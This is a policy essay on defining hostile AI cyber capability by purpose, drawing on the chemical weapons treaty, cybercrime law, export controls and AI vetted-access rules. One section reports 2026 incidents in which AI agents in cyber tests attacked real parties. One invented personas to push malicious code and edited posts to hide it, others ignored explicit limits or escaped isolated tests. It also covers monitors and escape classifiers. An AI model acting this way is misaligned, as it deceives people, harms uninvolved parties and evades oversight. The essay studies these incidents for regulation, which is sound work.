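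Such a channel would still be worth having alongside a ban. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni wanted her convention to include something similar, because she thought governments could easily mistake a cyber accident for the start of a war. She would have required members to warn one another as soon as they detected an attack from their own territory.

The newest agreement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing of AI models "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Geers thought a cyber convention would need the support of at least the United States, Russia,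 China and the European Union, and neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call.

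## Which existing cyber rules already depend on purpose?

Many government rules for criminals, exporters and spyware companies already depend on what a hacking tool is for, but no treaty bans governments from hacking one another for hostile purposes. AI companies have added their own rules because they have to decide which customers may use their strongest cyber models.

### Tools made for crime

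The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001, requires each member's domestic law to criminalize breaking into computers, intercepting data, damaging data and seriously disrupting computer systems (Articles 2 to 5). Article 6 requires members to punish people who make, sell, import or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for one of those crimes, and possessing such a program can be a crime too. Members can opt out of much of Article 6, but they must still ban supplying passwords for criminal use.

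The drafters wanted to stop a black market in hacking tools before anyone used them. The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty describes a long debate about dual-use tools. The drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but prosecutors would rarely have been able to prove that. They also considered covering every tool and letting the owner's intent decide the case, but rejected this because only a person's state of mind would then have separated a criminal from a legitimate seller. They settled on tools designed "primarily" for crime, which courts judge from the tool itself, and expected that word to exclude most dual-use tools.

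A prosecutor must also prove that the accused specifically intended someone to use the tool to commit a crime. Article 6 expressly exempts tools made for authorised testing or for protecting a computer system.

Article 6 therefore has a subjective test and an objective one, as the chemical criterion does, but a hacking tool is criminal only if it fails both, whereas a stock of chlorine is a weapon if it fails either. If a gang planning to rob a bank downloads a free network scanner, having it isn't an offence under Article 6, because security staff everywhere use the same scanner.

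A general-purpose AI model is in the same position as the scanner, because its makers didn't design it mainly for crime. But if someone retrained an open-weight model to break into banks and sold it to gangs, Article 6 would probably apply, since the seller would have adapted it for crime.

The treaty also has a weak version of a quantity test. Members may require a person to hold a certain number of items before possession becomes a crime, because the number helps to prove intent. This makes more sense for passwords than for programs. Holding ten thousand strangers' passwords is more suspicious than holding one, but an attacker needs only one copy of a program.

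Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime uses almost the same wording and also exempts authorised testing. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. The Record's *US declines to join more than 70 countries* reports that more than 70 countries signed that weekend, including Britain, China and Russia, but the United States declined. The convention needs 40 parties to take effect, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, and signing closes on 31 December 2026. Viet Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN convention against cybercrime* reports that in April 2026 Vietnam became only the third country to ratify it.

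The United States joined the Budapest Convention, but Russia and China never did. These rival governments have still accepted nearly the same purpose-based wording for hacking tools, in different treaties. They gave up fairly little by doing so because the wording is aimed at criminals. The Budapest Convention punishes only acts committed "without right", and the Council of Europe explains that this excludes lawful government action to protect national security or investigate crime. The convention therefore doesn't require a government to prosecute its own military hackers for breaking into a foreign ministry on orders.

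### Export controls and the list approach

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on a list of military and dual-use goods requiring an export licence. It has 42 members, according to SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm. Its decisions aren't binding until members put them into national law. The European Union implements them through a regulation that applies directly in every member state.

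During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments had used Western surveillance software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France responded by persuading the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to add "intrusion software" to their export control list in 2013. The definition, which Hinck (2018) explains in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, was entirely technical. It covered software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, if the software also extracted data or changed how a program ran so that it would execute outside instructions.

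The countries controlled the products that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, such as the spyware kits that companies sell to police, and the technology for developing such software. They did not control the intrusion software itself. The controls are not a ban, but a company has to apply for a licence and wait, and the government may refuse.

Security researchers objected because their own work fitted the description. Companies such as Symantec and FireEye pointed out that antivirus software and similar products also hook into a system and change how its code runs. The control on technology would have covered proof-of-concept exploits, which researchers use to show that a flaw is real. When the United States proposed its version in 2015, officials said potentially any exploit sent abroad, or even shared with a foreign national, would need a licence.

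Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a serious flaw in a router made in Taiwan and needs to send the manufacturer a working exploit so its engineers can reproduce the problem. Under the American proposal, she might have had to wait for a licence while criminals looked for the same flaw.

After many complaints, the US Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. American negotiators failed to get narrower language in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. The members limited the software control to products specially designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, and excluded software that only carries out updates authorised by a system's owner or operator. They also exempted technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident, so the researcher in Boston could now send her exploit.

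Those exemptions describe what the technology is for. The 2013 definition described only what the software did, and it failed to separate attackers from defenders because both need software that does the same things. The members kept their list but had to add purposes to make it workable. Hinck noted that the fix was incomplete, since a legitimate tool used for neither disclosure nor incident response could still be controlled.

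The United States went further when it wrote the control into its own rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) describes an exception that lets companies export these products without a licence to many customers, including banks and hospitals in any country not under embargo. Government customers in listed countries generally don't qualify. The exception also doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product against a computer system without its owner's permission. An American exporter therefore has to consider the buyer's purpose as well as the product's features.

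The US rules also leave two large gaps. They don't apply to publicly available software, so they wouldn't have restricted the free scanners and password crackers that the attackers connected to Claude in 2025. The same exemption would probably cover an open-weight model. And the main software control still doesn't cover exploits themselves, although separate rules for military equipment may.

Wassenaar's list resembles the chemical treaty's schedules, but it has no general definition of a hostile hacking tool. If engineers invent something that doesn't fit the list, companies can export it until the members notice and agree on new wording. In 2019, for example, the members added software "specially designed or modified" for military offensive cyber operations, as the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik describes.

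### The Pall Mall Process

Export licences do little to control how a government uses a hacking tool after buying it. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools or services. Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with this market, which includes spyware, software flaws and hackers for hire.

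In April 2025 the process produced the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), a voluntary code that tries to separate responsible from irresponsible use. Use is irresponsible if it endangers security, human rights or the stability of cyberspace and also either lacks "appropriate safeguards and oversight" or conflicts with international law or the UN's framework for state behaviour. Read literally, the code treats a government's use as responsible even when it threatens another country's security, provided that the use has appropriate safeguards and oversight and stays within those rules.

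Supporters of the code promise to use these tools only where necessary for lawful purposes. The code gives national security and defence, the investigation of serious crime, and cybersecurity as examples. Supporters also promise to license exports only to a specific user and for a defined, legitimate purpose, and to record who authorised each government's own use.

The Pall Mall list is much looser than the chemical treaty's, which is closed and permits military uses only if they do not rely on poisoning people. The words "such as" leave the Pall Mall list open, and "national security and defence" could cover most of what a military hacking unit does. A chemical treaty with an exception that broad would have permitted the arsenals its drafters wanted to abolish.

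Twenty-seven countries now support the code, including the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Russia, China and Israel do not. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies that campaigns against the spyware business, cites a study in *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* that found little evidence of any supporter changing its behaviour. Spyware companies were still present, or had technical infrastructure, in seven of the supporting countries. The code permits lawful sales, so a spyware company's presence doesn't by itself breach it. But it is also hard to show that the code has worked. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation, says supporters have no clear way to report or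 track what they are doing.

On 11 November 2026, fourteen governments endorsed a second set of guidelines, this one for commercial hacking companies. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that the guidelines call on these companies to vet customers, build in safeguards, watch for abuse and stop sales when serious misuse is a credible risk. Companies that ignore the guidelines face no penalty. The French foreign ministry said the guidelines do not call into question uses "that states consider legitimate" in national security, defence, policing of organised crime or cybersecurity.

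Monitoring after the sale matters because a customer's purpose can change. A police force might buy phone spyware to follow a kidnapping gang and use it a year later on a journalist. The licence would have correctly stated the buyer and a lawful purpose on the day of the sale. Access Now, a digital rights group, wanted the guidelines to require kill switches, which could disable a tool in such a case, but the governments didn't include that requirement.

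### Vetted access to AI models

AI companies face the same problem more directly, because their customers use the tool on the company's own service. OpenAI's answer is Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for vetted security workers. In April 2026 the company began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026).

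OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a guide from mid-2026, describes levels of access that depend on how risky the work is. Ordinary users got a model with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got one that interfered less with jobs such as analysing malicious software. A smaller group could apply for a specialised model for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. At every vetted level, customers may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test.

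Applicants for business access tell OpenAI who they are and what they plan to do, and complete an identity check that includes a government-issued document. If they lie or fail to report a material change, they breach the contract. They may not share their access with outsiders, and OpenAI can cut them off whenever it thinks it necessary.

OpenAI's definition of abuse includes dual-use work done with malicious intent, without permission, or beyond the permission given. Any one of these is enough, so a tester who has the owner's permission but plans to sell the stolen data breaks the rule, as does a well-meaning student who tests a hospital's network without asking. In this respect the policy is closer to the chemical criterion than Article 6 of the Budapest Convention is, because good intentions don't excuse the lack of an objective justification.

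Anthropic also sorts users by purpose, through its three tiers of access for qualified security professionals.

Vetting makes a false claim of purpose harder to sustain. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that it worked for legitimate security firms. It would have needed a plausible organisation and someone willing to show identity papers to pass OpenAI's checks. A criminal gang might find that difficult, but an intelligence service can set up a front company or take over a real customer's account. OpenAI doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

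OpenAI's terms for government customers allow approved users to do only authorised defensive work and prohibit them from using the programme for offensive operations. No cyber treaty contains such a rule. The rule is only a condition of service, so an army that dislikes it can negotiate with another supplier, train its own model or download an open-weight one.

### Who decides what the purpose is?

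The rules differ most in who has the final word on purpose.

| Rule | Who judges purpose | Main evidence | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Each member at home, with the OPCW and other members able to challenge it | Types and quantities of chemicals, and evidence of intent | States, and everyone under their control through national law |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | National courts | The tool's main design purpose and the suspect's intent | People and companies |
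| Wassenaar control on intrusion software | National licensing officials | Technical features, the buyer and the expected use | Exporters |
| Pall Mall code for states | Each government, for its own conduct | Legal authority, records and oversight | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| OpenAI's vetted access | The company | Identity, stated use and permission to test | Customers, by contract |

Only the Chemical Weapons Convention both binds governments' own conduct and gives other governments a formal way to dispute their claims about purpose. In a hacking case, a court can reject the defendant's stated purpose after police have seized the laptop and read the messages. Under the Pall Mall code, a government that says its spyware serves national security has to convince only its own institutions.

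### Why permission from the owner matters so much

Judges, export officials and AI companies need firmer evidence than a person's account of their own motives, and they repeatedly rely on whether the system's owner gave permission. The Budapest Convention exempts testing that the owner has authorised. The American export exception does not apply if the exporter has reason to expect use without the owner's permission. OpenAI requires permission for any system that the customer doesn't own or operate.

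Permission is useful because someone other than the tester can confirm it. Suppose a hospital hires a security company to attack its network, under a contract that names the systems, dates and people involved. If the police notice the attack, they can call the hospital to check. A criminal could forge a contract, but the hospital would deny hiring him. The owner is also the right person to ask, because an intrusion harms the owner first.

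Even in peacetime, the test can have awkward results for honest people. Hackers without permission have sometimes found serious weaknesses that the owner then fixed, and the Council of Europe notes that this made some countries reluctant to criminalise every intrusion. The Budapest Convention lets members add conditions to the offence, such as dishonest intent. Many companies avoid the problem by giving standing permission through bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report flaws.

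Permission to look for flaws also can't determine what happens to an exploit afterwards, because anyone, including a criminal, may search for flaws in a copy of Linux on their own laptop.

The permission test fails almost completely between hostile states. No foreign ministry will authorise a rival's intelligence service to read its email. A treaty that treated every intrusion without the owner's permission as hostile would ban nearly all cyber espionage, and governments that rely on it would refuse to sign. If the treaty made an exception for espionage, a lack of permission would no longer help to identify an attack, because the owner has agreed to neither spying nor sabotage.

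Governments can also authorize their own hackers. A military hacker may have written orders and legal approval that are valid in the country that sent him, but the victim's government will regard him as a criminal. The Budapest Convention avoids this conflict by excluding lawful government activity, but a treaty on attacks between states would have to address it.

A government can even prepare for an attack while acting only with the system owner's permission. It could build a replica of a neighbour's power grid, tell its own AI agents to break in, and improve them until they succeeded every time. The government owns the replica, so it has authorised every test.

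## How would the criterion read if it were written for AI cyber capability?

The general-purpose criterion could cover a government that rehearses an attack on a replica of its neighbour's grid, because the criterion applies to what people hold and plan as well as what they do.

Writers in nearby fields have argued for purpose-based rules. In *Easier Said Than Done* (2014), Brown and Metcalf draw on their work as American military lawyers to argue that treating every hacking technique as a weapon is impractical. They would judge a tool by its primary purpose. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues for regulating AI systems by their intended use and foreseeable effects, regardless of the hardware used to train them. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from NTI, a Washington group that works on weapons of mass destruction, finds that the Biological Weapons Convention's focus on intention has helped it adapt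 to new technology. To apply this approach to AI hacking, a drafter would need a counterpart for each part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon.

### What takes the place of the toxic chemical?

The Convention's definition of chemical weapons starts from toxic chemicals, but a definition for AI hacking could start from the model, an agent built on it, the exploit, or the access an intruder gains.

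Applying the criterion to the model itself would be the broadest option. That breadth is not disqualifying by itself, since the chemical definition also starts by covering bleach. But a ministry might run one model both for its own programmers and for a team planning to black out a neighbouring country. If the ministry held chlorine for a waterworks and for an attack, the tonnes meant for each could be classified separately. Both groups use the same model file, however, so either the whole model is a weapon or none of it is. The types-and-quantities test can't distinguish the two uses either, because one copy of a general model is enough to write payroll software or break into a bank.

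Members would also have to ensure that nobody on their territory used such a model for a forbidden purpose, which would mean supervising everyone who writes software with AI. Lin notes in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons* that many people regard programming as a medium for expressing thoughts. He finds it hard to imagine meaningful governance of the technology if they are right.

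An agent is easier to classify than a model alone, because the instructions, tools, passwords and goal added to the model are evidence of what the agent is for. Two agents might use the same model, but one has orders to list the flaws in a hospital's network and stop, while the other has to encrypt the patient records.

Lin divides a cyber weapon into penetration, which gets it into a system, and a payload, which does something there. The payload is most like the poison in a chemical weapon. The exploit, which achieves the penetration, is roughly like the shell, so it is further from the harm. But many payloads are ordinary commands. Grid engineers, for example, routinely send the command that opens a circuit breaker, and banning such commands would make as little sense as banning chlorine.

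Access to a target's network has no good chemical equivalent. It is as if an army had already put chlorine inside the enemy's buildings and could open the valves at any time. Access isn't an object, but it is closer to causing harm than a stored exploit is, and it is on someone else's property.

The most workable choice is to cover agents, exploits, harmful programs and access, and to leave out models. The rule should apply whether a person or an AI system produced the item, just as the chemical definition covers toxic chemicals however they are made. If it covered only AI-made exploits, a government could claim that its staff had written its exploits by hand.

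The drafter might also replace "weapon" with the clumsier but less troublesome "hostile cyber means". *Scenario 10*, a legal guide from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), explains that a state that classes a capability as a weapon must use it in line with the law of armed conflict. According to Brown and Metcalf, the same activity can be uncontroversial when its stated purpose is intelligence but need a government-wide review when officials call it an attack with a weapon.

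### What counts as harm?

A cyber treaty needs its own description of harm, and physical damage is too narrow. In *The Regulation of Cyber Weapons*, Tsagourias and Biggio (2022) test the definition in the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations. It counts stopping a system from working as damage only if someone has to replace components or reinstall the system. They conclude that this would exclude Shamoon, a virus that deleted data from more than 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. They would include programs that neutralise or incapacitate things. This broader definition also fits the chemical model better, since a gas doesn't have to do permanent damage to be a weapon.

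The description can't cover every minor attack, though. Elliott (2009), in *Weighing the Case For a Convention to Limit Cyberwarfare*, warned that these are so constant that treating each as a possible violation would overwhelm any system of verification. He suggested thresholds for the scale, duration and severity of an attack, like those in the treaty against using environmental modification as a weapon. Such thresholds work well for judging an attack that has happened, but they are harder to apply to preparations because nobody knows yet how much damage the attack would do or how long it would last.

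### Which purposes should a treaty permit?

Research, software development, defence and testing with the owner's permission are easy to list as permitted purposes. Law enforcement needs tighter wording than it got in the chemical treaty. A drafter could limit it to court-authorised operations on the country's own territory. Some governments would object that police often don't know which country a gang's server is in until they have broken into it.

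Espionage is the hardest purpose to classify as permitted or prohibited. Spies and saboteurs break into systems in the same way, and Brown and Metcalf write that intent is often the only difference between a military operation that collects intelligence and one that does damage. Victims who discover an intrusion early can't tell which kind they have found. Lin points out that most countries spy on others, and that each regards its own spying as beneficial and everyone else's as harmful.

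If a treaty had a closed list of permitted purposes, omitting espionage would effectively ban it, which few governments would accept. The drafter could list it, and the chemical treaty's phrase "purposes not prohibited under this Convention" would make this less embarrassing because members would not be declaring spying lawful. But a government whose hidden program was found in a foreign power station could then say that the program was only there to read data.

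A better answer is to rule out that excuse where a wrong guess would be most dangerous. Members could agree to stay out of the control systems of one another's power grids, waterworks and hospitals, regardless of purpose. Intelligence services would lose some information, such as how much spare capacity a rival's grid has in winter, but they could still spy on other targets, such as the energy minister's email.

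Military use raises a similar problem. The chemical treaty lets armies use toxic chemicals only for purposes that don't rely on poisoning people, such as rocket fuel. Copied into a cyber treaty, that rule would let an army use AI to repair its own networks but never to attack an enemy's. Elliott expected the United States to reject any general limit on developing or using military cyber capability, and to insist on a right to retaliate in kind, which the chemical treaty rules out with the words "never under any circumstances."

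An exception for every lawful military operation would be too broad. Governments could excuse almost anything they stockpiled in peacetime by saying they were saving it for a lawful war, as a general could with a store of phosgene before 1925.

A middle course would permit cyber operations in armed conflict, under the law of war, but keep grids, waterworks and hospitals off limits even then. This would sometimes give odd results. An air force might lawfully bomb a substation that feeds an enemy air base, while its hackers could not switch the substation off, even though doing so would probably kill fewer people. Tsagourias and Biggio note that disabling a military command system causes less suffering than destroying the building. Similarly, the chemical treaty bars a soldier from using tear gas on an enemy he may shoot. Grid engineers would struggle to tell a limited attack from the start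 of a general one, as soldiers would with mild and deadly gases.

The limit would also constrain armies in peacetime. Elliott writes that the effect of a cyberattack depends on small details of the target at the moment of attack, so keeping a reliable capability may require probing the target from time to time. An army that has to stay out of a foreign grid can't be sure of being able to switch it off later. Some governments would refuse to give up that assurance.

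### What could replace tonnes?

A types-and-quantities test that counted copies of software would be pointless, because anyone can copy it for free. A few other things may be worth measuring.

The number of unpublished flaws a government or company holds is a poor measure of its purpose. Suppose a security company uses AI to find 400 flaws in January and reports them all to the manufacturers within a month. In April it may still hold 150 unpublished exploits because the manufacturers are working on fixes. An intelligence agency that finds 40 flaws and reports none would look harmless by comparison. It is better to ask whether the holder has told the people who can fix the flaws, and how long it waited.

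AI also makes a stockpile less necessary. Lin notes that a cyber weapon can often work only once, because using it reveals the flaw it exploits. In the past, this gave governments a reason to keep spares. If a government's model can find new flaws whenever it needs them, the government can be nearly as dangerous without a stockpile.

Implants, programs that an intruder hides in someone else's system, are better evidence of purpose. Their number matters because, as Lin explains, a large-scale effect may require attacking many different kinds of target at once. A spy might need access to only two or three control rooms to understand a country's grid. If investigators found implants in 60 of the country's 80 control rooms, espionage would be a poor explanation.

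An implant's type is a limited guide to what it could be used for, because its operators can often send it a new payload. One that can only read data today may be able to open circuit breakers tomorrow. The treaty would therefore have to rely heavily on where the implant is installed.

Agents tuned to a particular target are also suspicious. Lin says that a cyber weapon against industrial machinery may need a test site that closely copies the target. Stuxnet's makers tested it at Israel's Dimona nuclear complex before using it on Iran's centrifuges. A country that trains an agent on a copy of its own grid is probably defending it, but defence is much less plausible if the copy is of a neighbour's grid and the neighbour doesn't know about it. Matching equipment alone is weak evidence, because two countries may buy the same controllers, but a copy that includes the network addresses and exact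 layout of one foreign power company is harder to explain.

### Programs designed for one kind of harm

The chemical treaty's clause on "specifically designed" munitions may transfer best, because analysts can take some programs apart and see what they are for, as engineers can with shells. Brown and Metcalf describe how Stuxnet checked whether it had reached a computer controlling a particular set of centrifuges. If it had, it sped them up and slowed them down until they broke, while the monitoring screens showed that everything was normal. Elsewhere it deactivated itself, according to Tsagourias and Biggio. No research or defensive purpose explains that combination, so analysts can infer what Stuxnet was for without testimony from its programmers.

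AI agents may leave even clearer evidence of their purpose. People often write an agent's instructions in ordinary language, and training records show what its developers rewarded. If the developers rewarded an agent for each substation it disconnected, its purpose is fairly clear.

On the other hand, a capable agent may not need a special design. Stuxnet's makers had to put the details of the centrifuges into the code before releasing it, but an agent can study a network after it gets in. An army could keep a general-purpose agent that normally tests the army's own computers, then give it one hostile instruction on the day of an attack. Until then, the cyber clause wouldn't cover the agent, just as the chemical clause doesn't cover a crop sprayer. The cyber clause should work well against the programs that states have built so far and less well as agents improve.

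### A draft article and five cases

An article made from these parts might read as follows. It is only an illustration, and nobody has proposed it.

1. Members shall never develop, acquire, keep, transfer or use hostile cyber means, or help anyone else to do so.
2. "Hostile cyber means" are the following, together or separately, whether people or AI systems made them:
   - (a) exploits, programs that can seriously disrupt computer systems or what they control, AI agents equipped for intrusion, and access to a system without its owner's permission, except where intended for purposes not prohibited, as long as their types, numbers and locations are consistent with those purposes;
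   - (b) programs and AI agents specifically designed to disrupt or damage a protected system without its owner's permission.
3. "Purposes not prohibited" are:
   - (a) research, software development and other peaceful work that involves no entry without the owner's permission;
   - (b) protecting computer systems, including testing them with the owner's permission;
   - (c) law enforcement that a court has authorised, on the member's own territory;
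   - (d) military operations in armed conflict that comply with the law of war and do not target protected systems;
   - (e) collecting information for a government without disrupting or damaging the system.
4. Members shall not keep access to the controls of a protected system in another country without the owner's permission, for any purpose.
5. "Protected systems" are those that supply civilians with electricity or water, and those that hospitals use to treat patients.

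A general coding model is outside this article because paragraph 2 lists agents and programs but not models. Once someone gives the model scanning tools, stolen passwords and a list of banks, it becomes part of an agent equipped for intrusion and falls within the article. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign showed with Claude Code that this step is small.

Paragraph 2(a) covers a red-team agent, and paragraph 3(b) exempts it while it stays on systems whose owners have agreed to the test. Say a bank hires a testing firm, and the firm's agent finds a route from the bank into the network of its payroll supplier, which hasn't agreed. If the agent follows that route, the exemption no longer applies, even though the firm still means well, because the test doesn't justify the agent's location. National laws would need to excuse honest mistakes, perhaps by punishing only people who act knowingly.

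The article is weakest against a stockpile of undisclosed exploits. An intelligence agency with 40 of them can say that some are for espionage and the rest for a future war, and paragraph 3 allows both. The agency would have more trouble explaining an exploit for a controller that only waterworks use, if it had never warned the manufacturer. A stricter article could require members to report every flaw within a year, but governments that depend on secret exploits would oppose that.

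An implant in the controls of a foreign grid breaks paragraph 4 whatever its purpose, but one in the power company's email server doesn't, as long as the government that put it there only reads the messages. A foothold in the company's office network is harder to classify if an intruder could reach the controls from it, and negotiators would have to decide how close to the controls is too close. AI agents that can cross a network in hours are a reason to draw that line well away from the controls.

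A ransomware kit is a package for locking a victim's files and demanding money to unlock them, often with a website for collecting payment. No purpose listed in paragraph 3 requires the whole kit. A security laboratory might keep a sample of the locking program to work out how to recover people's files, but it doesn't need a payment site or a list of victims. The types-and-quantities test works almost as well here as it does against tanks of mustard gas. Members would have to ban the kit in national law, and a government that helped the sellers would itself break paragraph 1.

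### When an agent attacks without orders

In each of these cases, someone decides what the software is for. Programs have always been able to do things nobody intended, and an early definition of cyber weapons based on the attacker's intent, which Reinhold and Reuter (2021) summarise, already allowed for that. Lin gives the example of the Morris worm of 1988. Its author meant it to copy itself once onto each computer, but because of an error it copied itself repeatedly and crashed around 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. The worm was still following its code, whereas an AI agent can choose a victim its operators never thought of.

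That happened in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and given the agents access to the open internet to download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

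In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and the institute found no resulting harm. The agent had no instruction to deceive anyone and none to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed.

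The institute's purpose was defensive testing, which paragraph 3(b) of the draft article permits, and Anthropic's model was there for that test. If only human intentions count, the institute, a government body, broke no rule even though the agent it ran attacked an uninvolved party. The types-and-quantities test works slightly better, because one could argue that an agent equipped for intrusion should not have been connected to the open internet when its target was a simulation. But the institute had a reason for the connection and says that such settings were common practice, so it could make a respectable defence.

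Lawyers might instead look for a purpose in the model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely what Mythos 5 says matches what it does. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and edited that summary, adding signs that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, using a simulator without internet access to supply the results of its actions. Separately, they asked it questions about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

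With about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's limits. Yet it attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in the experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

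A court would therefore get one account of the model's purpose from its answers and another from its actions. The reasoning that models write down as they work is no more reliable. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated, sometimes only because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use these assistants keep such files too.

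Anthropic had already learned to distrust these statements. In July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access, and said the models apparently believed everything was simulated. In September it reported a fourth incident and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. In the worst of the four, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used passwords leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic re-ran parts of that incident, the model stopped only after it received unambiguous evidence that the internet was real.

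Other models were more responsive. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company because it shared a name with the fictional target, even though the model recognised that the company was real. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clear limits on an agent's task can evidently help, but they don't work equally well on every model.

Anthropic added two reports to the record in October. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs with Mythos 5. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as Claude exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server or getting round a fee to reach data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic called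 the real-world impact minimal.

Other companies and ordinary users have had similar surprises. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In Australia, someone asked an agent to book an early-morning gym class, and it hacked the gym's system and removed another customer's reservation, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

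### A duty to prevent attacks

Article VI(2) of the chemical treaty, which makes each member police the use of toxic chemicals at home, offers a different kind of rule. A sixth paragraph of the draft could adapt it:

6. Each member shall adopt the necessary measures to ensure that AI systems on its territory or under its control do not enter or damage other people's computer systems, unless the owner has agreed or the member has ordered it for a purpose in paragraph 3. This applies even if nobody intended the entry or damage.

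The last sentence has no equivalent in Article VI(2), because chlorine doesn't look for a way out of its tank.

Recent practice suggests what the necessary measures might be. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) accepts that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that detects when a model is trying to escape a test or has unexpectedly reached the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards, but these would have missed Mythos 5's malicious package because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A treaty should therefore rely primarily on barriers and use such monitors as a supplement.

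Governments can already pressure developers. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic's disclosures prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems. Paragraph 6 would commit every member to do something similar at home, to benefit other countries as well as its own agencies.

The main advantage of paragraph 6 is that it removes an excuse. If an army's agent shuts down a foreign port, the army could say that the agent acted alone. Under a rule based only on intent, that is a complete defence, and after the incidents of 2026 it is a believable one. Under paragraph 6, the army would be admitting that it lost control of its agent. Investigators could ask whether the agent had internet access, who was watching it and how quickly they stopped it. The institute did well on the last of these, ending every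 run within an hour of the alert.

A duty to prevent can't replace the ban on hostile purposes, though. Losing control of an agent is a lesser wrong than ordering an attack, so a government that had planned an attack would have reason to plead carelessness. The duty also doesn't cover stockpiled exploits or a dormant, well-controlled implant. And if "ensure" is as strict as it appears to be, a country would be in breach every time a citizen's downloaded model misbehaved, even in a minor way. Members would probably read it as a duty to take reasonable care, with stricter standards for laboratories and armies than for people at home.

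The treaty could treat recklessness, which falls between an accident and a plan, as intent. *The LLM Mirage* proposes judging AI systems by their foreseeable effects as well as their intended use, and what a government can foresee has changed quickly. The institute says it wasn't clear before July 2026 that models trained to behave well needed explicit instructions to leave outsiders alone, but it is clear now. When Anthropic simulated one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behaved in similar ways about 30 percent of the time. A government that knew those figures and still gave such an agent hacking tools and an open connection could hardly call the resulting attack an accident.

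## What did chemical verification rely on that cyber lacks?

A treaty can treat recklessness as intent, but its members still need evidence of what the others are building and running. OPCW inspectors get much of their evidence because poison is a physical substance. Someone has to make it somewhere, it has weight, and it leaves residue. Software has almost none of these properties.

| What inspectors rely on | Chemical weapons | Cyber |
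|---|---|---|
| Measurable quantities | Tonnes made, used, sold and left over have to add up | One copy of an exploit is as useful as a thousand |
| Identifiable plants | Large vessels, tanks, waste treatment and safety equipment | Ordinary offices and computers |
| Traces they can sample | Residue in soil, water and pipes | Logs and files that the owner can edit or encrypt |
| Production that takes time and equipment | An arsenal needs large vessels and a lot of raw material | An exploit may take hours or days, and another copy takes seconds |
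| Destruction that nobody can undo | Burned or neutralised agent is gone | Nobody can prove that no copy remains |
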